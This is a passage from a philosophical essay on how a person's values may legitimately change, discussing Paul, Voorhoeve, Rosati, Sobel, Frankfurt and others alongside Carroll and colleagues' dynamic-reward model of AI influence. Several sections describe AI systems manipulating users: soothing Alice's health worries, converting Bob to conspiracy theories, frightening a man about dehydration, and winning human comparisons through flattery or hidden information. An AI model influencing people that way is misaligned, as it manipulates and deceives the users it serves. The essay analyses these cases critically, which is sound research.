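Paul may overstate how special these experiences are. Strohmaier and Messerli cite a comparison of studies by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people mispredict their future happiness at the same rate whether or not the experience is transformative. That counts against the idea that parenthood is especially hard to predict, but it helps the altruist only a little, because the finding concerns happiness and she wants to know what she will value.

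People can also sometimes choose without knowing the value of the new experience. Reuter and Messerli give a method for doing this. *Preference Change* illustrates it with a woman who gives 40 per cent of the weight to whether her partner wants a child, 35 per cent to money, and 25 per cent to what having a child will be like. Her partner wants one, and money counts equally for both options. Before she considers the experience, having a child scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575, and not having one scores 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175. Even if the experience counts entirely against having a child, not having one scores only 0.425, so she can decide without knowing what the experience will be like. The method fails if motherhood would change her weights. Reuter and Messerli found that parents and people without children gave roughly similar weights, which suggests that this may not happen often.

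Paul's argument is easier to answer with a personal standard, because many of its clauses do not require the person to assign a value to the outcome. The altruist can find out that a company profits from changing her, or that a drug would cause the change, without imagining what she would be like afterwards. Paul's argument does create difficulties for direction clauses and any other clause that needs a forecast. But the earlier self can still accept an influence whose outcome she cannot imagine, provided that she approves of how it works.

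She can also write clauses that allow exploration, such as: "I may spend up to three months in any way of life that I can leave, even if I cannot yet say what is good about it. Nothing I come to value there counts until I have been away from it for a month." This clause would have let Daniel go to his concerts and kept Elsa out of her cult. But it would also let the altruist read the novel, since she can put it down at any time and would probably still be an egoist a month later. A clause like this is safe only alongside her other clauses, such as the one about books that convert most of their readers.

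Paul's solution has a similar gap. She suggests that people decide whether to have a transformative experience based on whether they want to discover what it is like and who they would become. Strohmaier and Messerli object that this conflicts with her view that an authentic choice depends on imagining the outcomes. For a personal standard, the more serious problem is that wanting to discover something does not distinguish one kind of discovery from another, since the altruist would also learn something new from the cult or the bliss machine.

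Irreversible changes also can't be tried out first. Ullmann-Margalit recommends approaching big decisions in small steps, so a couple unsure about marriage might live together first. But Strohmaier and Messerli note that nobody can try out having a child, and an afternoon with a nephew is a poor substitute. The earlier self then has to judge the change mainly by how it would come about, or refuse it.

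### The current self decides

If the current self decides, the mother may amend the pace clause, because she holds the standard when she amends it. People don't have to obey rules they have abandoned, and there is no starting date to choose. The rule also fits a common view of rational choice, that a person should act on her present preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli attribute to the philosopher Isaacs the view that she should do so even when it means stopping her future self from getting what she will want.

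The weakness of this rule is drift. Suppose the altruist scores her concern for strangers at 90 out of 100, and her standard accepts any change that costs her no more than 10 points. She takes a demanding job and falls to 80. She moves to a richer neighbourhood and falls to 70. New friends, a large mortgage, a bitter dispute at a charity and a few years of fatigue each cost her another 10 points:

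90 → 80 → 70 → 60 → 50 → 40 → 30

She ends at 30 after six steps, each allowed by her standard. At 90 she would have refused to fall to 30 at once, and her standard would have justified her refusal, but she never faced that choice. Her standard never changed, so keeping it stable would not have helped.

If the first self had set a floor of 60 for her concern, she could have taken the first three steps but not the fourth, from 60 to 50. The floor has to be a fixed number. A rule against falling below two-thirds of her *present* level also sets the floor at 60 when she starts, but the floor drops to 40 when she reaches 60 and to about 27 when she reaches 40, so all six steps pass. A limit on total change over a period, like the one in *Constructive Alignment*, has a milder form of this fault. If she may lose 30 points every five years, she stops at 60, waits for the next period, and then continues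 to 30.

The fixed floor gives the earlier self part of the decision again, which brings back some of the risk of lock-in. It would block the fourth step whatever caused it. Perhaps at 90 the altruist was giving away so much that she neglected her health and her friends, and her later changes came from honest thought about what she owed them. The seven numbers show only that she ended up somewhere her first self would have refused to go, and they would be the same whether she had matured or her ideals had worn away.

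### The later self decides

The later self has the advantage of hindsight. Daniel can now hear what he was missing, so his judgment of his weeks of listening seems better informed than any he could have made at the start. People often judge their own education this way and thank a teacher they disliked at the time.

But this rule relies on self-ratification, which means approving a process on the basis of values that the process produced. The altruist would be glad to have read the novel once it had made her an egoist. Elsa may be grateful for her cult, and users of the bliss machine for the machine. A process can therefore pass the test just by changing a person's values thoroughly enough. Opposite processes can also pass. Suppose one novel would make the altruist an egoist, another would make her give away all she owns, and she would be glad of either change afterwards. Both novels pass,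 so the rule doesn't help her choose between them.

Carroll and colleagues show the danger by continuing Alice's story. Her assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly but content, and she endorses what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her when she first asked for its help. Carroll and colleagues think a standard way of training chatbots resembles this rule. People compare a chatbot's answers after reading them, so an answer can win by using flattery or hiding information to change the reader's mind.

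Disapproval from a later self is more informative than approval, because a process that shapes someone's values can easily lead her to approve of it. Strohmaier and Messerli cite a study in which about a fifth of parents regretted parenthood, which is useful evidence for someone deciding whether to have a child. The contentment of the other four-fifths is weaker evidence, because raising children may have produced the values by which they judge it. The altruist could therefore treat later regret as a reason to undo a change, where that is still possible, without treating later approval as proof that the change was legitimate.

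### The artist and the banker

In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve describes a disagreement between a person's earlier and later selves that persists even when nothing has gone wrong in between. He asks how to measure a person's welfare if it consists in satisfying the preferences that person would have after ideal deliberation.

Voorhoeve distinguishes limited preferences from extended ones. Limited preferences compare situations from a single outlook, as when an artist, given their love of art, prefers a studio to an office. Extended preferences also compare outlooks, so they can rank life as a poor artist who loves art against life as a rich banker who loves banking. Voorhoeve thinks extended preferences are the ones that matter, because people care about which values they have. Someone devoted to a friend, for instance, also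 wants to stay devoted.

His example is a struggling artist who could go to business school, become a successful banker and come to love banking. On the 0-to-1 scale of the artist's extended preferences, the best outcome is to be a successful artist with an artist's outlook, and the worst is to be a struggling artist with a banker's outlook. He values his present life at 0.8, meaning he would be indifferent between keeping it and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of the worst. He values life as a successful banker who loves banking at 0.3, but if he became that banker, he would value it at 1.

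There are two obvious ways to judge the change:

- If each life counts for what the person living it thinks of it, business school raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. Help in remaining an artist then counts for less than help in becoming a banker, although staying an artist is what he wants.
- If his present preferences judge everything, business school lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3. Once he is a contented banker, an offer to turn him back into an artist would count as a benefit, although he would hate the idea.

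An average of the two outlooks, weighted by how long he holds each, has some of both faults. If he had spent thirty years as an artist and then ten as a banker, evening classes in art appreciation would count as making him better off, even if he now saw no value in them.

The comparison of 0.8 with 1 is also somewhat suspect, because each outlook has its own scale. A score of 1 means only that he has what he now likes best. A person with modest wishes could reach 1 easily, so judging each life by the outlook the person has while living it would favour whatever makes people easy to please.

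Voorhoeve assumes that no coercion, oppression or damage to the man's reasoning caused the change, and that neither the artist nor the banker objects to this way of changing. Most clauses of a personal standard deal with these matters. If the route through business school violates none of those clauses, only a direction clause remains, and the artist and the banker would write opposite ones. The dilemma also concerns welfare, and a legitimate change could still leave the man worse off. Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with different outlooks can all recognise, including the conditions that let them keep or develop the values they want. Such a list would give both the artist and the banker some protection, but it would not come from either one's standard.

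### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues offer a mathematical model in which these choices have exact consequences. A Markov decision process is a standard model of an agent choosing actions step by step in order to collect reward. They extend it to a dynamic-reward version with five parts, ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*<sub>θ</sub>⟩:

- *S* is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states, which cover anything that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
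- *A* is the set of actions open to the AI system.
- *T* gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the system's action.
- *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score that the person in cognitive state θ gives to action *a* when it takes the world from *s* to *s*′.

An ordinary model has a single reward function, so the best course of action is the one with the highest expected total reward. In this model, different versions of the person can score the same event differently. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every version. The designer then has to choose which version's scores count.

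In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob scores showing the theories at −100 and doing nothing at 10. Conspiracy-minded Bob scores the same actions at +100 and −100. The table gives the totals over three rounds when Bob starts in his natural state.

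| Objective | Whose scores count | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is in each round | 100 | 30 |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |

Under real-time reward, Bob's first score is −100, but the two later scores of +100 outweigh it. Over only two rounds, converting him would total 0 and not converting him would total 20, so the system would leave him alone. With three or more rounds, it converts him. Under final reward, it converts him even if there is only one round, because the converted Bob gives that round a score of 100.

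Using the initial reward lets the earlier self decide, which leads to the same kind of lock-in. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one. If he returned to his natural state and asked the system to stop, it would convert him again. Using the final reward lets the later self decide.

Real-time reward adds up Bob's scores over time, so the scores of the conspiracy theorist he becomes can outweigh natural Bob's. This differs from letting the current self decide, because natural Bob would refuse the first showing and the change would not happen. Myopic reward, another objective that Carroll and colleagues consider, is a closer match, since the system looks only one step ahead and uses the person's present scores. It leaves natural Bob alone but keeps showing conspiracy theories to a Bob who already believes them.

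None of these matches is exact, because the reward functions score the system's actions, not the changes in Bob. Natural Bob can give a low score to being shown conspiracy theories, but he has no way to report that he objects only to how the videos would change him, or that he would accept the same beliefs from a friend who argued for them honestly. A personal standard would need another function that takes the change from θ to θ′ and the action that caused it, and returns yes or no. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model expresses preferences about influence only indirectly, and they suggest that letting reward functions evaluate moves from one reward function to another could help capture legitimacy and autonomy.

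The gap matters even for initial reward, which can fail to protect the values a person starts with. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to write, but if he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life and would score each further step of it at −10. Because his original self wants him to be a poet, a system that maximises initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though this destroys his ambition to be a poet. If he had a standard forbidding changes that would turn him against poetry, his earlier self could stop this.

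Carroll and colleagues also show that we may not be able to tell which changes are acceptable from the numbers alone. In their example, Diana is tired, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She does not want nudges now, but once she has exercised and has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the nudge and condemn the conspiracy theories. Anyone who judges the cases differently must be relying on something outside the model, such as how each influence works or what the person wants to become. A personal standard is one place to record such information.

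### All selves must agree

If no single self can be trusted to decide, perhaps a change should need the consent of all of them. Carroll and colleagues make this idea precise with a condition called unambiguous desirability. Let *EU*<sub>θ</sub>(π) be the total reward that the person in state θ would expect from the system's policy π, which is its plan for how to act. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

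*EU*<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ *EU*<sub>θ</sub>(inaction) for every θ in Θ.

Every version of the person that could come about must consider the policy at least as good as the system doing nothing. If several policies qualify, the system picks one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another.

The condition would protect natural Bob, who loses 110 points each time the system shows him a conspiracy theory instead of doing nothing. It would also prevent the trainer from ever nudging Diana, because her tired self objects. In both cases, inaction is the only policy that meets the condition. The more the possible versions of a person disagree, the less the system may do. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if every action is ruled out, the system's designers should ask whether to build it at all.

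The test does not apply to inaction, because the condition only compares other policies with it. Conspiracy-minded Bob scores inaction at −100 a round, but his objection has no effect. If inaction also needed everyone's consent, he would veto it, and no option would be left. Someone therefore has to choose a default, and the choice favours whichever self likes that default. For the altruist, the default is to leave the novel unread, which favours her over the egoist she might become. For a schoolgirl whose teacher has set the same novel as homework, the default would be to read it.

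The condition includes every cognitive state that some policy could bring about, so a version of the altruist that only a cult could produce would have the same veto as her present self. Limiting the veto to her actual selves would exclude that version as long as she avoids the cult. But she cannot ask selves who do not exist yet, and which of them will exist depends on the changes she allows.

Requiring every possible version of a person to agree can still permit something objectionable. Carroll and colleagues imagine a man who drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and who always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI system can make him more anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units and drinks two. Every possible version of him rates this at least as highly as inaction, so the condition allows the system to frighten him. Yet his satisfaction, judged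 by the standards he holds at the time, falls from −1 to −5. A channel clause against influence through fear would have ruled this out, but the condition cannot include one because it compares only the scores of actions, not whether anyone objects to the means.

### Weighing the selves

A weighted vote would avoid the deadlock. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person treat their past, present and future selves as a group, with the present self deciding on the group's behalf. Future selves deserve some weight because the decision affects them. Past selves may deserve some because they made sacrifices that put the present self where it is. These duties to past and future selves allow a wide range of weights, and Pettigrew thinks someone who doesn't currently want a child can rationally adopt one because of the weight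 they give to the parent they would become.

*Preference Change* gives the example of Anne, who has long dreamed of a family but would now rather travel. Her past and future selves value having a child at 2 and travelling at 1, while her present self values a child at 1 and travelling at 2. If the weights are 0.1 for the past, 0.6 for the present and 0.3 for the future, a child scores 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.4, and travelling scores 1.6. Now suppose there are two possible future Annes who share the future's weight equally, and one of them would value having a child at 5. The score for a child rises to 1.85, which is higher than the score for travelling, so Anne should have a child.

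That may be good advice for Anne, but the bliss machine makes people value it above everything else, and this method would count their enthusiasm in favour of using it. The more completely a process converts someone, the more strongly the method would favour it. Pettigrew partly answers this by giving less weight to selves whose values are further from the present ones, which would reduce the machine user's influence on the altruist's decision. The weighting would do much less to limit drift, because the next self is only 10 points away at each of the six steps.

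The altruist could instead let different selves judge different changes. Her current self could judge ordinary changes and amend most clauses, which would let her accept the love she feels for her child. Her earlier self could keep control of the fixed floor of 60 under her concern for strangers, and she could reopen any change that she later regrets and can still undo. She would then have to decide which self may remove the floor. If her self at 60 may remove it, the fourth step will take two decisions instead of one. Otherwise, her earlier self controls her values, however good her reasons for changing them.

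## Why a person's own standard should have authority, and the objections

The altruist can ask why a rule should bind her just because she wrote it, whichever of her selves is allowed to remove the floor. The case for her standard's authority comes mostly from a debate about what makes things good for a person, where philosophers had to explain why the wishes of a wiser self should matter to someone who isn't that self.

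### Two-tier internalism

Internalism about a person's good is roughly the view that something can make her life better in itself only if she is capable of caring about it. If she didn't care at all about a supposed good, it would be hard to see how it was good *for her*. But people often don't care about what would be good for them, because they are misinformed or thinking badly. Internalists therefore tend to ask what a person would care about in better conditions.

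However, the self a person would become in much better conditions may be a stranger to them. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being would rather fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors than with happy puppies, and it can't explain why in terms Carlsmith could follow. He would agree with it if he became it, but that doesn't settle whether he should give up the puppies.

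The philosopher Connie Rosati dealt with this problem in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996). Under her two-tier internalism, something (X) can be good for a person only if two conditions hold:

1. If she were in conditions C, and thought about her actual situation as someone about to step into it, she would want X for her actual self.
2. In ordinary optimal conditions, she would care about what she would want for herself in conditions C.

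Hawkins (2019) explains both sets of conditions in *Internalism and Prudential Value*. C stands for conditions that improve a person's judgement so far that it cannot go wrong, such as full knowledge and perfect rationality. Ordinary optimal conditions are much more modest: most people are in them most of the time, and they exclude only states such as being asleep, drunk, delusional, clinically depressed or in the grip of intense emotion.

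The phrase about stepping into her actual situation is there because an ideal self has different needs. If the altruist knew everything about foreign aid, she would not need an introductory book on it, but she would still want her actual self to read one.

The second condition matters most for a personal standard. Suppose C is "after five years of arguing about ethics with people who disagree with me". The altruist, sober and rested, cares what she would want then. Now suppose C is "after reading the novel". She already knows that she would then want to be an egoist, but this gives her no reason to become one, because she doesn't care what she would want after reading it. So of the two, only the five years of argument can bear on her good.

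Rosati's view concerns welfare, but it suggests an argument about value change. Any account of a person's real values has to pick some conditions of reflection and give authority to the results. If the person doesn't care what she would think in those conditions, the results are only facts about someone she might become. Her preference-change preferences show which conditions she does care about, so a standard built from them has authority for her that a procedure chosen by someone else may lack. The argument also helps a man who worries that his idealised self would be a villain, because he doesn't have to obey the villain if he wouldn't care what the villain wanted.

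The argument has two weaknesses. First, Rosati's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so something can meet them without being good. Similarly, a change could meet the altruist's standard and still leave her with a value not worth having. Second, caring comes in degrees, whereas a standard is either met or not. The altruist may care somewhat about what she would think after five years of argument without wanting it to settle the matter. Rosati's second condition shows that a standard needs the person's concern behind it, but not how much concern would justify a veto.

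### Enoch's question and Sobel's answer

Subjectivists about welfare think that a person's desires make things good for her. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why subjectivists should look to idealised desires at all. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) sets out Enoch's argument and replies to it.

Enoch compares consulting a person's desires to reading a watch. Charging the watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time, which the watch may fail to show. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, every reading would be right and nobody would have this reason to charge it. Subjectivists think that desires make things good, so they seem to have no reason to improve a person's desires before consulting them. The obvious alternative is to use her actual desires, but this gives bad results. For example, a woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without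 knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable.

Enoch also rejects the answer that idealised desires give more plausible results. He thinks many theories could give the same results, so a subjectivist needs some further reason to prefer this one. He also denies that idealisation is justified by people's habit of imagining an option vividly before deciding whether it would be good for them. He takes that habit to show that people believe in values independent of their desires. He exempts subjectivists who admit that they are revising the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel points out that many leading subjectivists are of this kind.

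Two-tier internalism suggests a different answer: the altruist has a reason to consult the self who has argued about ethics for five years because she already cares what that self would want. This reason depends only on an attitude she has now, not on a truth about value that the better-informed self would detect. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a similar justification when he wrote that any rational deliberator has a general interest in being factually informed. A personal standard doesn't need a claim about any rational deliberator, because it has to fit only one person.

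Sobel's own answer, which doesn't depend on what the person thinks of idealisation, is that a desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not really a desire for that thing. The woman wants a marriage to the sweetheart she imagines, and that marriage isn't one of her options. Accurate information about what each option would be like lets her desires respond to the options as they are. He compares this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have the taster cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the tasting order, and they can do this without any prior view about which flavour ought to win.

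He also denies that subjectivists should start from actual desires. A visitor who asks locals where to eat doesn't find it threatening that their answer will change what she wants. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream but would love it already has a connection with it that makes it suit her.

This is a good reply to Enoch, but it supports a different safeguard from the altruist's. Sobel wants people to know what an option would be like, including how it would feel, whether or not their own standard allows them to find out. The woman considering the bliss machine probably can't learn how it feels without using it, and using it would change what she values. On Sobel's view, then, it seems that she should use the machine and that her new devotion to it would count as an informed desire. He could reply that the machine also trains her with reward. But so do travel and romantic love,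 so he would need a way to separate the information from the training. Her own standard could do this by letting her hear from users but not use the machine herself.

Even without such machines, perhaps nobody could have all the information. Sobel himself argued in the 1990s that a person can't know what every possible first kiss would be like, because after a few she could no longer experience one as a first kiss. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises the problem of Voorhoeve's artist and banker for anyone choosing between a religious and a secular life, since the person would come to love and hate different things in each.

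Neither Rosati's view nor Sobel's would fully satisfy Enoch. Some subjectivists avoid appealing to hypothetical desires by privileging a subset of actual ones, such as those a person identifies with most strongly. Enoch replies that they need a reason for privileging that subset, just as others need a reason for idealising. Privileging the altruist's attitudes about reflection needs a reason too, since they are only some of her attitudes. The philosopher Dale Dorsey is more optimistic about idealisation. He argues that subjectivism itself requires it, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose, and that both sides of the dispute have overlooked how different its roles can be.

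### Martha, Maud and the trouble with ideal conditions

Sarch (2010), in *Internalism about a person's good*, rejects all five of Rosati's arguments for internalism. Sarch accepts that the two-tier version is probably the best statement of the idea, but argues that it is false because it is inconsistent with every substantive theory of well-being, meaning every theory of which things are good for people, such as pleasure or achievement. Hawkins's example of Maud, a religious ascetic who believes that pleasure comes from the devil, helps to show how the two could conflict. If hedonism is true, pleasure is good for Maud. But under two-tier internalism, pleasure can be good for her only if she would care about the verdict of some ideal version of herself who wants it for her, and hedonism doesn't guarantee that she would.

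Hawkins's own criticism starts from a distinction between goods a person has now and goods she could have later. She thinks a simpler rule is enough for present goods. Suppose Samia writes for a newspaper but neither enjoys it nor sees any value in it. Writing is not good in itself for Samia now, whatever a wiser Samia might want for her. Hawkins concludes that a thing is good for someone now only if she responds to it positively, or would if she were aware of it.

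That rule could not replace the altruist's standard, because it would not protect her from becoming an egoist. Once the novel had converted her to egoism, she would respond very positively to looking after herself. Hawkins offers the rule only as a necessary condition, so it doesn't imply that egoism would then be good for the altruist.

Hawkins denies that goods a person could have later must be linked to her present concerns. Martha is an artist who suffers bouts of severe depression. A drug would end them and make close relationships possible, but it would alter her personality and make her art much worse. Suppose life on the drug would be the best one open to her. Even on a good day, knowing all the facts, Martha might not be drawn to it. Hawkins thinks a theory of welfare can still imply that it is her best choice. If Hawkins is right, a standard that rules out drugs could keep Martha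 from the best life available to her, and its authority over how her values change would be no guide to how well her life goes.

Hawkins also doubts that Rosati's conditions C exist. Judgements made under them would have to be reliable about what is good for a person, and everyone in ordinary optimal conditions would have to accept conditions C as authoritative. But people disagree about which conditions make for good judgement, and some clear-headed people give authority to judgements that are ill informed or irrational. Maud may trust very different conditions from Martha, and neither set need be reliable.

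A defender of personal standards can accept this disagreement, because such standards are meant to vary from person to person. Martha's conditions would have authority over Martha, and Maud's over Maud. But this gives up part of the appeal of ideal conditions, which was that judgement in them could not go wrong. If Maud trusts only what she would think after a month of prayer and fasting, she may, by that standard, keep a belief that makes her miserable for life. Hawkins can call this a mistake, because she thinks there are facts about what is good for Maud. A subjectivist who treats Maud's own standard as final will find it much harder to say what the mistake is.

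### Divided about how to reflect

Carlsmith raises three objections to letting a person's actual attitudes choose her idealisation procedure, and all of them apply to a personal standard. One is that people are conflicted about how to reflect as well as about what to value. Someone who hoped a procedure would resolve her conflicts may find that she is equally torn between procedures. Telling her to use the best procedure for choosing a procedure doesn't help, just as it doesn't help to tell a committee that can't agree on a voting system to vote under the best one.

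Defenders might say that a person is already following some method for working out her values, even if she couldn't describe it, and that reflection only has to complete it. Carlsmith doubts that most people have anything so definite. If someone asked the altruist on different days how she wanted to reflect, her answers might depend on the weather, her breakfast or the books she had read last. She might also give different answers about which of those days best represented her.

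A more promising reply is to tolerate some indeterminacy. Committee members who disagree about voting systems may still all reject a system under which everybody loses. The altruist can proceed in the same way. Suppose she is torn between two draft standards. One lets only sound argument change her values, because she distrusts strong experiences. The other lets only first-hand experience do so, because clever arguments have misled her before. She can admit a change that both drafts allow, refuse one that both forbid, and treat the rest as undecided:

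| | Argument draft | Experience draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cult's drugs and chanting | Refuse | Refuse | Refused |
| A year in a refugee clinic, with long discussions of what she sees there | Admit | Admit | Admitted |
| A valid proof that distance doesn't matter morally | Admit | Refuse | Undecided |
| The novel | Unclear | Refuse | Undecided |

The experience draft rules out the cult because by "experience" she meant experience of the world, not of drugs. The argument draft doesn't clearly allow or rule out the novel, which contains no errors of logic but may not contain much argument either. So her divided standard protects her from the cult but leaves her original problem unsolved. This is likely to happen often, because her drafts tend to disagree about the cases over which she already felt torn.

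Carlsmith ends up closer to existentialism than to the search for a hidden true self. He thinks that people partly create their standards by choosing them, and that no fact about what they would choose in other circumstances can relieve them of the choice. On this view, the altruist can adopt one of the drafts without discovering which was hers all along, as a person torn about marrying can still make a vow. The vow binds her even though she might have refused on another day.

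But a vow gets part of its force from the person who receives it, who can hold the maker to it or release her. The altruist makes her vow to herself, so she can release herself whenever she likes. And if breakfast really did tip the balance, an influence that her standard would never have allowed helped determine which standard she chose. That may be tolerable, since every standard has to start somewhere, but choosing a standard doesn't remove the contingency that made her want one.

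### Why higher-order attitudes should win

The second objection is that a desire about another desire doesn't obviously have authority over it. Carlsmith's example is Harriet, who wants her co-worker to fail and suffer, but also wishes that she didn't want this. Her spite and her wish are both desires, even though most people assume that the real Harriet is the one with the wish. Sobel reports a similar complaint from the philosopher Michael Smith, that people who base reasons on desires have no grounds for favouring second-order desires over whichever desire is stronger.

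The classic defence of higher-order desires comes from Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt compares drug addicts who crave the same drug. An unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this last desire a second-order volition. When the addict takes the drug anyway, he can truly say that a force other than himself made him do it. A "wanton" addict has the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one moves him. Frankfurt thinks second-order volitions are essential to being a person, and that through them the unwilling addict makes his desire to refrain more truly his own.

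Gary Watson replied in *Free Agency* (1975) that if second-order volitions are only desires, adding them to a conflict just increases the number of competing desires, and being second-order gives them no authority over the others. A person could be a wanton about his second-order desires too, and not care which of them prevailed. Appealing to third-order desires would raise the same question. Frankfurt had said that a person can end this series by identifying decisively with one of his desires, so that his commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson found this arbitrary, because it doesn't explain what is special about the desire at which the person stops.

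Frankfurt later offered an explanation in *The Faintest Passion* (1992). He said that a person identifies with a desire when he is satisfied with it, meaning that he has no active interest in changing how things stand within him. He doesn't need a further desire to approve of it. This stops the series, but it makes satisfaction matter more than a desire's rank. A person can be satisfied with a first-order desire he has never thought about, and the altruist after the novel would be entirely satisfied with her egoism.

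Watson thought authority comes from a person's judgements about what is worth doing, not from desires about desires. The unwilling addict judges that the drug is ruining his life. This judgement is first-order, because it is about the drug and his life, and it is why he wants to resist his craving. Watson's view seems right about the altruist. If asked why she won't read the novel, she would probably mention strangers who need her help before any wish about her wishes. Her rule would then get its authority from the altruism it protects. But if she ever stopped believing that strangers mattered, the rule would lose its support just when she needed it.

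Judgements of worth can also be worse than the feelings they condemn. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes he ought to turn him in. Huck regards his sympathy for Jim as weakness and blames it on his bad upbringing. On both Frankfurt's and Watson's views, these judgements seem to favour his conscience over his sympathy. Yet most readers think his sympathy was the best thing about him.

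Franklin, Armstrong and their co-authors advise that a weak meta-preference should not override a strong first-order one, which suggests weighing the two attitudes against each other. One could score the strength of each from 0 to 10, then subtract the strength of the wish to be rid of a desire from the strength of the desire itself, counting any negative result as zero. This rule and the scores below are only an illustration.

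| | Strength of the desire | Strength of the wish to be rid of it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cellist's devotion to music | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Harriet's spite | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Huck's sympathy | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| The unwilling addict's craving | 9 | 6 | 3 |

A strict hierarchy would remove all four desires, because in each case the person wishes to be rid of it. Weighing the desires by intensity keeps the cellist's love of music and at least some of Huck's sympathy, and still removes Harriet's spite. But it also keeps some of the addict's craving. Intensity is the wrong measure in his case, because the craving is strong for reasons that have nothing to do with how much he values the drug.

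The obvious fix is to score each desire by how far a person stands behind it instead of how strongly she feels it. The addict's craving would then score close to zero, but so might Huck's sympathy, since he doesn't stand behind it either. This scoring would also give higher-order attitudes priority again. I doubt any single formula can separate Huck from the addict without some view about which of their desires is worth having, and a personal standard was supposed to avoid relying on an outsider's view of that.

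Another defence of a personal standard is that it needs less priority over a person's other values than an idealisation procedure does. The procedure might remove Harriet's spite to produce her ideal self. When the altruist rejects an influence because it fails her standard, her values stay as they were, and her rule about books doesn't compete with her care for strangers.

This narrows the objection without removing it, because first-order values can also give a person reason to change. The altruist may love literature and badly want to read the best novel of the decade, in which case her rule does override a first-order desire. It seems right to weigh the two here. Her love of literature could reasonably outweigh mere unease about one-sided books, but a rule that protects something she has built her life around should be hard to outweigh. The clauses of a standard could therefore have different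 strengths, as comparisons do in Haret and Wallner's ranking procedure, and only the strongest would act as vetoes.

### Whether a standard can be mistaken

The third objection is that a standard that judges all of a person's other attitudes cannot itself be found mistaken. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) raises the same objection to naive moral relativism, the view that something is wrong for a person just in case she disapproves of it. Any moral attitude she held would then be right for her, so she could never make moral progress and would have no reason to reflect. The usual reply is that her present attitudes can be mistaken because they may differ from those she would hold after reflection. But if her present standard defines good reflection, that standard still cannot be mistaken.

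That matters because people's standards can be terrible. Carlsmith mentions people who would choose to fix their beliefs early and so remain ignorant forever, and others who would willingly stare at a whirling pattern that reprograms anyone who looks at it. Suppose a man despises foreigners and accepts moral arguments only from his countrymen, nearly all of whom share his contempt. He is unlikely to encounter an argument that both meets his standard and changes his mind. An outsider can say that he is wrong, but it is less clear how he could reach that conclusion himself.

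A debate between Simon Blackburn and Andy Egan addresses the same difficulty more generally. Blackburn is an expressivist, who thinks moral judgements express attitudes rather than describe moral facts. He is also a quasi-realist, who tries to show that expressivists can still talk about moral truth and error as other people do. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), he explains how someone can worry that her own moral views are wrong. She admires qualities such as information, sensitivity, imagination and coherence. She knows that other people have gone wrong because they lacked these qualities, and she may lack them too. On Blackburn's account, to fear that she is mistaken is to fear that she would give up her view if she improved in these ways.

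Egan's argument, in *Quasi-Realism and Fundamental Moral Error* (2007), runs roughly as follows:

1. On Blackburn's account, a moral belief of mine is mistaken only if some improvement in my outlook would lead me to give it up.
2. Call a belief stable if no change that I would regard as an improvement would lead me to give it up.
3. A stable belief of mine would therefore survive every improvement, and so it can't be mistaken.
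4. I can work this out without examining the belief, so I know in advance that none of my stable moral beliefs is wrong.
5. I have no such guarantee about anyone else. Their stable beliefs would survive everything that *they* regard as an improvement, but perhaps not everything that I do.

The conclusion is that I must regard myself as immune to a kind of error that can affect everybody else, which Egan calls fundamental error. He thinks ordinary people don't believe they are immune to it, so the conclusion is a problem for a quasi-realist who wants to preserve ordinary moral thought.

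Step 3 depends on treating the changes I would regard as improvements as the only improvements there are. The man who despises foreigners wouldn't regard reading their books as an improvement, but it might be one. The argument would fail if he could accept this himself. On Blackburn's view, though, calling something an improvement expresses the speaker's own attitudes, so it is hard to see how the man could sincerely call a particular change an improvement while not regarding it as one.

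Blackburn replied in *Truth and A Priori Possibility* (2009) that he had tried to explain what people are doing when they judge that they may be wrong, whereas Egan had read him as defining what it is to *be* wrong. Without that definition, a stable belief is not guaranteed to be true. A person can accept or reject the claim "If I am stably convinced of something, then it is so", and a modest person will reject it. The man may be unable to say which of his deepest convictions is false, but he can still refuse to infer that they are true from the fact that he will never give them up.

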